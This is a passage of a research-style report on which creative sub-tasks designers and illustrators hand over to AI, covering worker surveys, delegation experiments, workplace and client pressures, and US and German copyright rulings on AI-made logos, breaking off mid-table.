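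By contrast, desktop publishers gave 4.50 to converting files for print or the internet, one of the highest ratings in the survey. Preparing the café's production files is much the same job. Their low rating for entering layout information is odd, because it sounds like the routine tasks that workers elsewhere wanted to hand over. The low rating may be due to chance, since the survey averaged only about seven ratings per task.

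Across all occupations, people wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of -0.28) and of tasks where they feared for their jobs (-0.22). The researchers asked 52 AI specialists to judge how well current AI could do each task, and their ratings correlated only weakly with what workers wanted (0.17). In Lubars and Tan's survey, people's own belief in the AI's ability was the best predictor of delegation. The two surveys are too different to compare directly, but together they suggest that willingness depends more on what people believe AI can do than on what it can actually do. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary.

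When workers gave reasons for wanting a task automated, they most often chose freeing up time for more valuable work (69.4 percent of cases). Repetitiveness and better quality followed at 46.6 percent each, and stress at 25.5 percent.

The figures on workers' fears come from a different part of the survey, in which workers described aloud how they imagined using AI in their daily work. Of all participants, 28.0 percent voiced a fear, concern or negative feeling. Within this group, 45.0 percent doubted AI's accuracy, capability or reliability, 23.0 percent feared for their jobs, and 16.3 percent missed human qualities in it. Stanford News' *What workers really want from AI* leaves out the 28.0 percent, which gives the impression that 45 percent of all workers doubted AI's accuracy. The actual share who said so was about 13 percent, which probably understates how many had doubts, because the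 question did not ask about fears.

Several people in the arts were willing to use AI for workflow but not for content. One wanted AI to make work less repetitive but added, "No content creation." Another would "never use AI to like replace artists" and would use it more for personal project management. This reluctance about particular kinds of task fits the survey's low ratings for sketches and concepts better than a general distrust of AI would. The interviews predate the agents that now work inside Figma and Adobe's programs, so they can't show how designers feel about those.

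### Creative work next to travel and money

Wheeler and colleagues asked a broader public a similar question between April and July 2026. Each of their 289 respondents rated nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, picked at random from five in that area. The five creative areas were game design, visual design, video editing, writing, and research for creative projects. The researchers scored automation preference from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), with 2 meaning "a moderate amount".

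Creative work averaged 1.93, the second-lowest score, between mental health and emotional support at 1.51 and physical health at 1.95. Travel was highest at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. The gap between creative work and travel is less than half a step on the scale, a much milder reluctance than the graphic designers expressed. This is probably because the surveys asked different people. The 2026 respondents included people who had never done the task, and for them visual design might mean something like a birthday invitation. The scenario also described it as making illustrations or mockups "from text-based descriptions", which is close to what an image generator does.

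The respondents were also used to AI, and 54 percent used chatbots or similar tools at least daily. Even so, across all areas they trusted an AI agent alone (3.02 out of 5) less than a human worker (3.41) or a human and an AI together (3.43).

The researchers fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much the preference for automation changes with one rating when the others stay the same, to data from 263 respondents with complete answers. Each additional point of trust in the AI agent went with a preference 0.473 points higher (estimated range 0.420 to 0.526). Having already used AI for the task went with a preference 0.164 points higher. Wanting the AI to lead (0.200) and expecting to save money (0.074) also went with a higher preference. Each point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI did the task went with a preference 0.077 points lower.

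Privacy had no detectable effect once the model included the other factors (0.003, with a range that includes zero). People did worry about their data, most of all in mental health and personal finance, and creative work was among the areas where they worried least. But their trust ratings may already reflect these worries, leaving little for the privacy question to explain. The lack of a detectable effect is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about privacy, and even weaker evidence for a designer working on a client's unannounced product.

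Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted at least a little automation how the AI should do the task. In about half of the usable answers, people wanted it to carry out the work or take action. The researchers also describe wanting to approve important steps as a recurring preference, but people explicitly asked for approval, choice or a final say in only 8.8 percent of the answers. The question did not mention approval, though, and people may not ask for something they take for granted. *Assistant or Actor?* asked students directly about approval, and they wanted it strongly for the email task and modestly for the low-stakes tasks.

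### A worked example with two café sub-tasks

To see what the coefficients mean in practice, suppose the café's designer compares two sub-tasks. One is exporting the finished logo for the sign maker and the cup printer, and the other is coming up with ideas for the logo. She trusts an agent "a lot" (4 out of 5) with the export, has used AI for it before and is "not at all worried" (1) about losing fulfilment. She trusts the agent "a little" (2) with the ideas, has never used AI for this and is "very worried" (4) about losing fulfilment. Her other ratings are the same for both sub-tasks.

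| Rating | Export | Ideas | Difference | Coefficient | Effect on preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent (1 to 5) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.473 | +0.946 |
| Has used AI for this task (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.164 | +0.164 |
| Worry about lost fulfilment (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 | -3 | -0.077 | +0.231 |
| Total | | | | | +1.341 |

The model predicts that her preference for automation will be about 1.34 points higher for the export than for the ideas. If she wanted AI to do "a little" of the ideas (1), she would want it to do somewhat more than "a moderate amount" of the export (2.34). Trust accounts for 71 percent of the difference. Worry about fulfilment has much less influence. Moving from one end of the worry scale to the other would change the preference by only 0.31, less than a one-point change in trust would.

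In practice, her other ratings would probably differ too. If her rating for wanting the AI to take the lead were also two points higher for the export, the gap would grow by 0.40, to 1.74.

Fulfilment may matter more to designers than its small coefficient suggests. The coefficients are averages over nine areas of life, including tracking lost baggage and cancelling subscriptions, where few people worry about losing fulfilment. Wheeler and colleagues did not test whether a factor matters more in some areas than in others. Worry and trust may also overlap, because a designer who wants to keep the ideas for herself has a reason to find fault with the AI's ideas.

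### Why the figures don't show causes

The regression shows which answers go together, but it can't show that trust makes people delegate. Respondents gave all their ratings in one sitting, about imagined situations. Someone who likes the idea of an AI agent planning a holiday may rate their trust in it highly for that reason, in which case the wish to delegate comes first. The regression adjusts for general attitudes towards AI, but someone can be enthusiastic about delegating one task and not others.

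Prior use has a similar problem, since using AI for a task may make people more comfortable with it, or people who were already comfortable may have been the first to try it. The coefficient also mixes differences between people with differences between one person's tasks, whereas the café example is about one person. An experiment could settle some of this by randomly assigning designers to see either a strong or a weak record of an agent's past work, then letting them decide how much of a real job to give it. If those who saw the strong record delegated more, that would show that the record caused the difference.

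The survey also can't rank individual creative tasks. With five scenarios and 289 people, each scenario received fewer than 60 answers on average, and the researchers chose the scenarios to cover common activities, not to compare tasks that differ in one respect. Answers across the whole survey had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so two creative scenarios would have to differ by roughly 0.47 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is as large as the whole gap between creative work and travel, so a slightly greater willingness to delegate video editing than writing would be weak evidence of a real difference. The survey has no separate scenarios for colour variants, sketches or production files.

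## Why do creators keep parts that AI could do?

Artists and designers keep some work for reasons that rarely apply to tasks like booking a flight. An illustrator may enjoy drawing, want the picture to look like hers, or need to draw to find out what she wants. She may think AI pictures look like everyone else's, or find that drawing something takes less time than describing it to an AI. Most of the evidence comes from small studies in which creators explain their choices, though a few surveys and experiments help to test those explanations.

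### Enjoyment and the personal signature

Enjoyment is the reason with the broadest support. Shao and colleagues found that the workers they surveyed were more inclined to keep tasks they enjoyed, and Ghia and colleagues found that workers were more inclined to keep tasks they found meaningful. Wheeler and colleagues describe what people get out of doing an activity, apart from its result, as the experiential value of human involvement.

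The general public is mildly reluctant to automate creative work. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, 18.3 percent of answers about creative work asked for no automation at all, compared with 16.0 percent across all nine areas of life. People also thought creative work needed slightly more collaboration between themselves and the AI (about 3.37 out of 5, against 3.24 overall).

People who make art for its own sake probably feel this more strongly. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) includes a beginner who found making art calming and said, "I really enjoy drawing old toys." A faster way to get pictures of old toys would not help this person. Professionals have deadlines, so they have to weigh enjoyment against time. Wanting to do the work themselves mattered to about half of Broadbent's Milan students, and that can mean enjoyment, pride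 or a wish to learn.

Creators' wish for a personal style is harder to separate from their complaints about the tools. *From Style Replication to Style Exploration* (2026) describes how artists develop a style by collecting and imitating works they admire, trying to understand why the other artist made each choice, and gradually absorbing what they learn into their own drawing. One artist in the study almost never used AI for this. Five complained that AI images may look appealing but have no working process behind them to study. Some also worried that relying on AI references would weaken their independent thinking.

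*The Art That Poses Back* (2026) asked contemporary artists to judge ChatGPT's imitations of their own works. They found the imitations lacking in context, meaning and intention. The artist Tom Chamberlain said the imitations made him want "more hand, more touch" and gave him "things to think against". This is limited evidence about delegation, because the artists were judging copies of finished pieces, and few of them would want to hand over a whole piece. They also had good reason to be hard on copies of their own work.

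Creators can feel that a work is theirs without making every mark themselves. *Protosampling* (2026) tested Atelier, a tool that puts AI-generated images on a canvas where the user can combine them, sketch and draw. Before trying it, one participant said they needed "a lot of input" into AI before the result could feel like theirs. Afterwards, participants' ratings rose most for malleability, meaning how far they could reshape the material. Another participant felt ownership on seeing the successive versions side by side, even though the source material came from a famous film. A third felt no ownership of AI images because they did not understand how the AI worked. This suggests that much of the sense of ownership comes from steering the work, which a tool can make easier or harder. The architecture students did something similar by hand when they remade AI images to keep a personal connection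 with their projects.

### Finding the idea by drawing it

Designers often sketch before they know what they want. According to *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026), which reviews earlier research, sketching helps designers search their own minds for inspiration and gives them something to react to as an idea develops. Because a sketch is quick and rough, a designer can try many directions without settling on one too early.

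Image generators skip the rough sketching stage because their first images already look finished. The risk is design fixation, in which a designer gets stuck on an early solution and stops looking for others. Suppose a designer asks for a café logo based on the café's old oven and gets a brick oven with steam rising from it. She may spend the next hour adjusting the steam. If she had sketched the oven roughly herself, she might have noticed that its door looked like a smile and used that idea for the logo instead.

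This argument applies to typing a request and receiving a polished picture, not to every use of AI. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* itself tests a way of working with AI that brings back sketching and deliberately uses imperfect AI images. *PaintCopilot* (2026) describes software that continues a painting in steps, alongside the painter. Its users liked it most when their idea was still open, and one wanted its help with "a basic idea that is not yet clear". These painters were still working things out on the canvas and could respond to each step, so their preference doesn't necessarily contradict the sketching research. When people are looking for ideas, the pace at which AI contributes may matter as much as whether it contributes.

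Designers may also keep making things in order to stay good at judging them. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper on AI and expertise, raises the worry that people who never write code will be unable to judge the code an AI writes for them, but notes that film critics judge camerawork without operating a camera. It proposes a framework for deciding when judging something requires experience of making it. A designer who stops sketching therefore won't necessarily lose her ability to judge sketches, but she has some reason to be careful about giving it up.

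### Sameness and the trouble with words

Several of the beginners in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* feared that AI would make culture more uniform and devalue original work, and the comic authors who used ChatGPT and Midjourney also complained about originality. These are opinions, not measurements of how similar AI outputs are. Even if they are right, sameness is a reason to keep only the sub-tasks where the result should be distinctive, such as designing a café's logo. It isn't a reason to keep preparing the file for printing that logo on cups, which should follow a standard format.

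Designers also have difficulty putting a picture into words. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* argues that typing a request bypasses the spatial reasoning they would use in a sketch. Describing the picture gets harder as their intention becomes more exact. Users of the software in *PaintCopilot* wanted tighter control when they had a precise result in mind. For styles such as anime, which need clear shapes, one said it was "easier to feel that the AI is not listening". This may be why a painter gladly hands over a background but keeps the face, since almost any plausible hedge will do but she wants a particular face.

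### What an explanation costs

Explaining a task to an AI can take so much effort that delegating it wastes time, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the café's designer needs 30 minutes to draw a small picture of the oven for the menu. With an image generator, each attempt takes her 8 minutes, including writing the request and checking the result. Each attempt has the same chance, p, of producing a usable picture, and she keeps trying until she gets one.

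She always makes a first attempt, makes a second only if the first fails (probability 1 − p), and makes a third only if both fail (probability (1 − p)²). The expected number of attempts is therefore 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p, and the expected time is 8/p minutes. Handing over the picture saves time only if 8/p is less than 30, so p must be more than 8/30, or about 0.27. A tool that fails half the time would still be worth using, because it would take her 16 minutes on average.

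The threshold rises if she enjoys the drawing. Let v be the number of minutes of other work she would give up for the enjoyment of doing it herself. Drawing the oven is then equivalent to giving up only 30 − v minutes of other work, so p must be more than 8/(30 − v). The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a tool that takes only 2 minutes an attempt.

| Value of drawing it herself (v) | What drawing it costs her (30 − v) | Chance of success needed at 8 minutes an attempt | Chance of success needed at 2 minutes an attempt |
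|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 25 minutes | 5 minutes | Never worth it | 0.40 |
| 30 minutes | Nothing | Never worth it | Never worth it |

If she values the drawing at 22 minutes or more, a tool that takes 8 minutes an attempt isn't worth using, even if it never fails. If she values it at the full 30 minutes, no tool is worth using, however fast it is.

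The calculation assumes, often wrongly, that each attempt is independent of the one before. If she can't put the picture into words, her second request will probably fail for the same reason as her first. Suppose she can describe only half the pictures she has in mind and doesn't know in advance which ones. Requests for those succeed 60 percent of the time, and requests for the others always fail. Her first attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, just enough to be worth making. If it fails, the picture is more likely to be one she can't describe, so the chance for the next attempt drops to 17 percent and she should stop and draw the oven herself.

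The 8 minutes also don't measure the effect of interruptions. One painter in *PaintCopilot* found that waiting for the AI could break the rhythm of drawing.

Software developers offer a comparison, since they face a similar choice and researchers have asked them about it directly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, all of them already using AI coding agents. They could give several reasons for working without an agent:

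- Doing the task themselves would be faster or easier (59 percent).
- They wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill (51 percent).
- Guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task (38 percent).

The answers about speed and about correcting the agent fit the calculation above, while the wish to understand or practise is closer to the designer's reason for sketching. Half the developers gave that reason, even though code is easier to check than a logo and they can often run a test to see whether the agent succeeded. The survey doesn't show how often each reason was decisive. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform and did not aim for a representative sample.

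Of the developers surveyed, 72 percent agreed that agents had made coding more enjoyable, and 83 percent that agents had reduced their workload. But 59 percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and one developer said that moving from writing code to reviewing it had changed how tiredness felt over a long week. Designers who hand over drawing and keep the checking might have a similar experience, but checking a picture differs from checking code, and we can't tell from this survey whether it would be as tiring.

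The same survey suggests that the reasons depend more on the person than on the kind of work. The developers rated how much independence they gave agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1 percent. The other 70.3 percent includes measurement error and differences in how individual developers treat particular activities. If designers resemble these developers, a list of "creative" and "routine" sub-tasks will predict little about what any one designer keeps.

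### Two experiments on willingness to delegate

Two studies have tested what makes people hand over creative tasks. In *From Inspiration to Delegation*, Weber, Kordyaka and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI system for early-stage design could inspire people, and whether inspired people would delegate more to it. In an online study, they gave 208 participants a scenario and measured two parts of inspiration, being moved by something ("inspired by") and wanting to act on it ("inspired to").

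In a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a step in between, people who felt more inspired by the AI's material were more inclined to entrust design tasks to the system. This is a little surprising, because people who feel inspired might be expected to want to do the work themselves. The published abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so readers can't tell from it how the effect of inspiration compares with that of trust.

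The result also doesn't prove that inspiration causes delegation, since participants who already like AI may report more of both. Feeling inspired doesn't guarantee a good idea, either. The research on fixation suggests that an impressive first picture can excite a designer and narrow her search at the same time. If the picture also makes her more willing to hand over the rest of the work, she may delegate more on projects where she has explored fewer ideas.

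Ho, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *From Users to Delegators*, looked at differences between people. More than 300 participants did writing tasks with AI help on a website built for the study, which recorded their small actions as they worked. The researchers therefore observed use as well as asking about it. They examined two decisions, whether to delegate to the AI and whether to work its suggestions into the text. They then related these decisions to four traits, which they group under the name "creation agency":

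- enduring involvement, a lasting personal interest in the activity
- knowledge self-efficacy, confidence in one's own knowledge
- ambiguity tolerance, being comfortable with unclear situations
- identity threat, the feeling that AI undermines who one is.

The study also compared creative tasks with planning tasks. Its published abstract reports preliminary results that some aspects of creation agency affected delegation and the use of suggestions, and that some effects depended on the type of task. It doesn't specify which traits mattered or how large their effects were. It is plausible that committed, confident writers keep more, and that people who feel threatened keep the story but let the AI make the schedule, but the abstract only partly supports this guess.

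*Meet Your New (GenAI) Assistant* (Wu, 2024), a master's thesis by one of the same researchers, reports an online field experiment with creative and practical tasks on the same theme. Both personal characteristics and the type of task significantly affected how much people relied on AI. The two projects are too closely related to count as independent confirmation. Together they make it likely that both the creator and the task affect reliance on AI, but they don't show which of the reasons creators give matters most.

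Research on identity threat is growing. *Between the Spark and the System* (Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) applies role identity theory, which treats a job as part of how people see themselves, to creative workers. It considers AI that ranges from supporting creative work to producing the result on its own. An illustrator who sees herself as someone who draws could lose part of that identity if AI makes the pictures, even if they are excellent.

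### Would better tools remove these reasons?

When creators explain why they keep a task, they may be mistaking the faults of current tools for their own preferences. If so, an illustrator who says AI lacks soul will stop saying so when the pictures improve, as people stop objecting to other machines once they work.

Public opinion gives this view some support. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley. They asked 2,357 American adults to rate samples from a list of 940 occupations, first with AI as it was and then imagining AI that could do the job better and more cheaply than a person. The share of occupations that respondents supported automating rose from 30 to 58 percent. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how well AI performs. For a small group of occupations, including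 clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people rejected automation however good the AI.

But these respondents were judging whole occupations, mostly ones they didn't work in. A café customer may be happy for AI to draw the menu even if the designer wants to draw it. The survey is a good guide to whether clients will accept AI pictures, but not to what work illustrators want to do themselves.

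Evidence on what people delegate also suggests that capability matters. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examined agent configurations published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and concluded that people delegate to agents mostly for work that current tools can already handle. A measure of what AI can feasibly do, combined with wages and education, explained about 58 percent of the differences between occupations. This is compatible with the weak link that Shao and colleagues found between AI's abilities and workers' wishes. People don't keep using an agent for work it can't do, so capability will shape what they build even if many of them still choose to do work that AI could handle. The GitHub data also come from early adopters, who are probably less attached to doing things by hand.

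Some resistance to AI has little to do with how well it performs. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents research in which a majority of Americans opposed to AI said their views would not change even if it proved safe and beneficial. The research covered four uses of AI, including art, and people's moral views of the four were closely correlated. The majority finding concerns only people already opposed to AI, and people are not always good at predicting when they will change their minds. Still, some beginners in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* objected to AI's environmental impact and to systems that operate without artists' permission or without paying them, and better pictures would not resolve either objection.

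Wheeler and colleagues argue that more capable agents won't necessarily make people want more automation, because the activity itself has value. Their survey results fit this view but can't confirm it, because they did not vary how capable the AI was.

The café calculation helps separate the reasons that should fade as tools improve from those that may last. Better output raises p, the chance of success, and tools that accept a sketch or a gesture reduce explanation time. Both improvements weaken the complaints about generic results and intentions that are hard to describe, so designers who kept a sub-task only for those reasons will probably hand it over. Neither affects v, the value of doing the work. A designer who sketches to find her idea, or because she likes sketching, still has that reason when the tools improve, although it may no longer be enough if the time saved becomes large.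 The wish for a signature should partly fade, because tools such as Atelier can restore some of the control that designers lose with a text prompt.

The value of doing the work may also change. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) offers an economic theory of machines that remove the meaning of a task. In this model the inventor can profit from the lost meaning, so development may favour machines for more meaningful, lower-paid tasks even when the invention leaves people worse off overall. The loss also reaches firms that never adopt the machine. Although this is theory rather than observation, it describes how enjoyment could fade even in designers who aren't persuaded by AI images. The café's designer might value drawing the oven less simply because she knows a machine could do it, even if she never opens an image generator.

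## How do employers, clients, colleagues and the law affect what is handed over?

Many creators can't simply follow their own preferences. If the café's designer worked for an agency, her manager might want her to use AI for the logo, but the client might forbid it. Most of the research on these pressures comes from software companies, where designers of apps and websites work alongside product managers and engineers.

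### Employers push and hold back

In *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) studied how 15 people in UX jobs dealt with AI at work. Most were designers and researchers, and they worked at startups and larger companies in the United States, Canada and South Korea. Between May and July 2025 they joined online workshops of about two and a half hours, in five groups. Each person picked one of three invented situations and worked out how their own company would handle it: management ordering staff to use AI, a client with strict compliance rules, or a team that couldn't agree. All but one participant also gave an individual interview.

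Participants wanted AI mainly to save time, but managers usually decided which tools the company would adopt. One designer said the business wanted AI-generated interfaces even though the results were "currently trash". Another wondered whether adoption was "just checking a box". Companies often counted sign-ups and downloads, which don't show whether the work improved. One manager described having to push colleagues who objected to AI on ethical grounds.

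Several participants said they lost time to repeated prompting and to correcting mistakes. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, an experiment with Figma Make, found that people with the tool finished about 20 percent faster overall, but that designers analyzed separately had no significant total saving. An employer's order to use AI may therefore change what designers delegate without saving them much time.

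Pressure to work quickly can also lead people to delegate decisions they never meant to hand over. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami cite a 2026 study of 20 expert industrial designers, who reported such pressure and saw a risk of handing small decisions to the tool. For example, a designer with only an afternoon to choose the curve of a chair's arm may keep the one in the generated picture instead of comparing several.

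Employers who want AI also make it hard to use. In Cha and colleagues' study, large companies required security reviews and budget approval, which one participant said sometimes came "in week 7 of an 8-week project". Staff there often used AI tools unofficially until the tools became too valuable to ignore. Startups were more open to experiments. Designers in healthcare had to follow privacy law, and some clients in finance and consulting banned AI outright.

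An earlier study asked why designers leave AI unused. Cha and Wong (2025), in *Understanding Socio-technical Factors Configuring AI Non-Use in UX Work Practices*, interviewed 15 UX professionals from industries that included healthcare, finance and streaming. All had tried AI and all had at some point chosen not to use it, according to Tech Square ATL's *Why Some UX Designers Aren’t Using AI*, an article from Atlanta's technology district. Their reasons fell into three groups:

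- The work didn't suit AI. A large product has a fixed library of buttons, colours and layouts, and generated designs tended to depart from it. Several designers spent longer repairing them than they would have spent starting from nothing.
- The designers trusted their own judgment of people more. They found AI summaries of interviews "flat" and thought AI missed tone and contradictions.
- Rules and ethics stood in the way. One designer avoided generative AI on all confidential projects, and another uploaded nothing to the cloud because company policy prohibited it.

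These studies explain how workplace pressure operates, but they can't show how common it is. Each had only 15 participants, and Cha and Wong worked on both. The 2026 workshops also used situations drawn from earlier research on UX professionals, and people given a story about a compliance department will naturally talk about compliance.

*Beyond Automation* (2025), a separate interview study of 19 interface designers, suggests that company rules are one obstacle among several. Eight of the designers didn't use AI in their professional work. Some mentioned company restrictions, others mentioned poor results, and some hadn't needed it. Cost was also a problem, especially for freelancers, who have no employer to pay for a subscription.

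### Who answers for the result

People also keep tasks because they will have to answer for them. Ulloa and colleagues studied this at Microsoft between April and June 2025. They emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one division and received 885 replies. Of the respondents, 731 let the researchers examine records of their AI use, and 15 gave interviews of about half an hour.

Among the product managers who supervised nobody, 62 percent said they used generative AI daily or almost daily. They used it most for drafting or refining documents (73 percent) and summarising them (52 percent), and much less for prototypes and code (12 percent). While 81 percent agreed that it often saved them time, 56 percent said their work took no less effort. People who reported using AI more often tended to send more queries to Microsoft's Copilot, but the correlation was only 0.37.

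The researchers used the interviews and written answers to build a framework of what people consider before they delegate. It covers three concerns, each at three levels.

| | Identity | Accountability | Personal and social dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Does the task express my professional skill? | Will I be responsible for its quality and consequences? | How will I feel about myself if AI does it? |
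| Team | Which tasks do we normally give to AI? | What do my colleagues expect me to answer for? | Do colleagues support AI use or look down on it? |
| Organisation | Does the company see itself as a leader in AI? | Does this fit its rules on privacy and compliance? | Does the company encourage experiments? |

Product managers readily delegated formatting and meeting notes. They hesitated to delegate specifications, which tell a team what to build, because mistakes there have consequences and their name is on the document. One said they couldn't trust AI's output without a quick way to check it. If designers feel accountable in the same way, the café's designer should be more willing to hand over the cup artwork, which is easy to check, than the logo.

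Professional identity is a less reliable guide to what people hand over. Some product managers called writing their craft and refused to let AI do it, including a former journalist who valued having their own voice. But drafting and refining documents was the most common use of AI in the survey. Either these writers were a minority, or many people see no threat in having AI polish a paragraph. The survey combined drafting and refining in one option, which makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

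The framework also comes from an unusual workplace, since Microsoft sells AI tools and its staff had had licensed access to them for more than three years. Of the product managers without staff, 47 percent said their direct manager encouraged them to use AI. A quarter of the managers reported pressure from leadership to increase its use, and one participant wrote that "we have no choice". Only 14 percent of those without staff said unclear privacy or security rules limited their use, compared with 47 percent who mentioned quality or inaccuracy. Rules would probably matter more to a designer whose company hasn't approved any tool. The researchers didn't measure how much each concern matters, so the table lists considerations but can't predict what someone will delegate.

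### Colleagues and the fear of replacement

Colleagues can discourage or reward delegation. One Microsoft product manager felt discouraged by "anti-AI" teammates. Another thought that people were flooding channels with minor AI experiments to "appear relevant" because they feared for their jobs. In Anthropic's interviews with 125 creative professionals, 70 percent mentioned managing other people's judgment of their AI use. Designers may therefore hide their AI use from some people and exaggerate it to others.

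Participants in Cha et al.'s study wanted colleagues to disclose AI use before passing work on, and several compared this to citing sources on Wikipedia. They had practical reasons. One had received strategy documents with invented or broken links, and a Microsoft product manager described having to improve colleagues' unrevised AI text. In these cases, delegating to AI saved one person time but left someone else to check the work.

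Teams can also use AI to settle disagreements they ought to argue out themselves. One senior designer said colleagues accepted AI's answer because it seemed "less political" than choosing between two people's opinions. The team then delegates a decision that no member would have delegated alone, because each designer still has a view but stops defending it.

The largest source on the fear of replacement is a survey by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 23 percent of freelance creatives had benefited economically from AI, while 17 percent had already experienced precarious work because of it. Among all respondents, 47 percent of independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and small business owners,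 reported real economic gains, compared with 14 percent of employees of institutions.

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a fifth of respondents voiced concern about economic displacement. People whose work AI had sped up most worried more about their own jobs than people with smaller gains, but those it had slowed down were worried too. Some artists and writers in this last group found AI too rigid to help them but still expected it to make work harder to find.

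The sample is heavily biased towards people who like AI. Anthropic surveyed only volunteers with personal accounts, and it asked about their hopes before their concerns. Illustrators who refuse to use AI are therefore largely missing, and they may be the most worried. The Decoder's *Claude survey* points out that the data contain no enterprise users, so the survey provides little evidence about people whose employer supplied the tool. Claude also inferred people's occupations and worries from what they mentioned. The 17 percent is the share of freelance creatives who brought up precarious work, and the share who worry about it could be much higher or lower.

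Fear of being replaced can make people delegate less or more, though Anthropic didn't ask about its effect. Shao and colleagues found that workers wanted slightly less automation of tasks where they feared for their jobs. But one of Cha and colleagues' participants warned that people who don't use AI "will get replaced by those who do". Another kept automating interview transcripts and product documents even though he worried that he was losing his core skills and becoming easy to replace. People can hand over a task they want to keep because they think refusing is riskier.

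How the designer charges also affects her incentive to delegate. Suppose the café job takes 40 hours at €50 an hour, and AI would cut it to 30. If she bills by the hour, her fee falls from €2,000 to €1,500, and she gains only if she can fill the free hours with other work. If she has agreed a fixed price of €2,000, she earns about €67 an hour, which gives her a reason to delegate but also a reason not to tell the owner, who might ask for a discount.

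Few people in Anthropic's survey described clients or employers taking the gains in this way. About a quarter of the interviews indicated who benefited from the time saved, and 10 percent of those, or roughly one interview in 40 overall, mentioned employers or clients who asked for more work and got it. However, nobody was asked directly who benefited.

### What copyright protects

Copyright gives designers a reason to keep some steps even when AI would do them well. A client who pays for a logo usually wants to stop others from copying it. If the law does not recognize a human author of the logo, the designer may have no copyright to transfer.

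The U.S. Copyright Office says in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. A person may meet this standard if their own work remains perceptible in the output or if they arrange the material creatively. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office's view that, with the technology generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control".

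The US Copyright Office tested this with a request for a picture of a cat in a robe. The AI added a human hand and chose the clothes under the robe, though the request specified neither. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* says the Office reached the same conclusion about people who revise a prompt many times. The Office saw the case for giving them copyright as an argument from hard work, which the US Supreme Court had already rejected as a basis for copyright.

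Using AI for part of a work doesn't remove copyright from the rest. The TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office*, an article on a legal website, repeats the Office's example of a film with AI-generated special effects or backgrounds. The film as a whole can have copyright, but the AI-generated parts can't have it on their own. A comic author could therefore generate the hedges in her backgrounds and keep the rights in the characters she drew, but a rival could copy the hedges.

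US courts have settled only the extreme case, in which a machine is named as the author. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Court declined to hear the appeal of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the author of a picture. This left in place a ruling against him. Few designers want to name a machine as the author, though, and their own cases are harder. *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, by the intellectual property law firm Sterne Kessler, calls the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated work contested. It describes the case of Jason Allen, who went to a federal court in Colorado after the US Copyright Office refused to register his work. The firm advises people who use AI to document their own creative contributions.

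On 13 February 2026, the Munich Local Court (AG München) ruled that three logos made with AI had no copyright (*Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen*, 2026). A man had made them for his website, and an acquaintance had copied them. The way he made each one is directly relevant to what designers delegate.

- A laptop with a law book floating before its screen. The man's request was two lines long and asked for a simple but unusual logo. The court saw no creative decision in it.
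- An envelope in front of a building with columns. He had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters, but it left the choice of shapes and most of the colours to the AI. The court compared it to a written commission for a human designer.
- A handshake with a ringing bell. He chose one of four suggestions and then asked for changes, such as a different skin colour and more delicate hands. The court held that choosing was not enough by itself and that the changes were minor, technical or open-ended.

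The court accepted that prompts could in principle earn protection if the person's creative choices dominate the result. This is somewhat more generous than the US position, but the man still lost on all three logos. Like the US Office, the court gave no credit for time or effort. The ruling is from a local court and doesn't bind other courts. The two men had argued about the question beforehand, and the court suspected they were suing partly out of academic interest.

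Under both countries' rules, a designer who accepts an AI logo as it stands or changes it only slightly (the "full" and "high" levels of use in the comic study) probably has little or no copyright in it. Her claim is much stronger if she draws the oven herself and has AI clean up the lines, because people can still recognise her drawing in the result. Copyright gives her no reason to do the research or export the files herself. The café's owner may also be able to rely on trade mark law, which protects a sign that identifies a business, whoever or whatever drew it. Illustrators usually can't, because a picture in a book doesn't identify a business.

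### When the demands conflict

These pressures affect different sub-tasks. For example, an agency designing the identity for a café chain might want its designers to use AI wherever it saves time, while the chain forbids the agency to upload the chain's data and wants a person to draw the logo.

| Sub-task | Why the agency wants AI to do it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising interviews with the chain's customers | Less time spent reading | Privacy rules and the client's ban on uploads |
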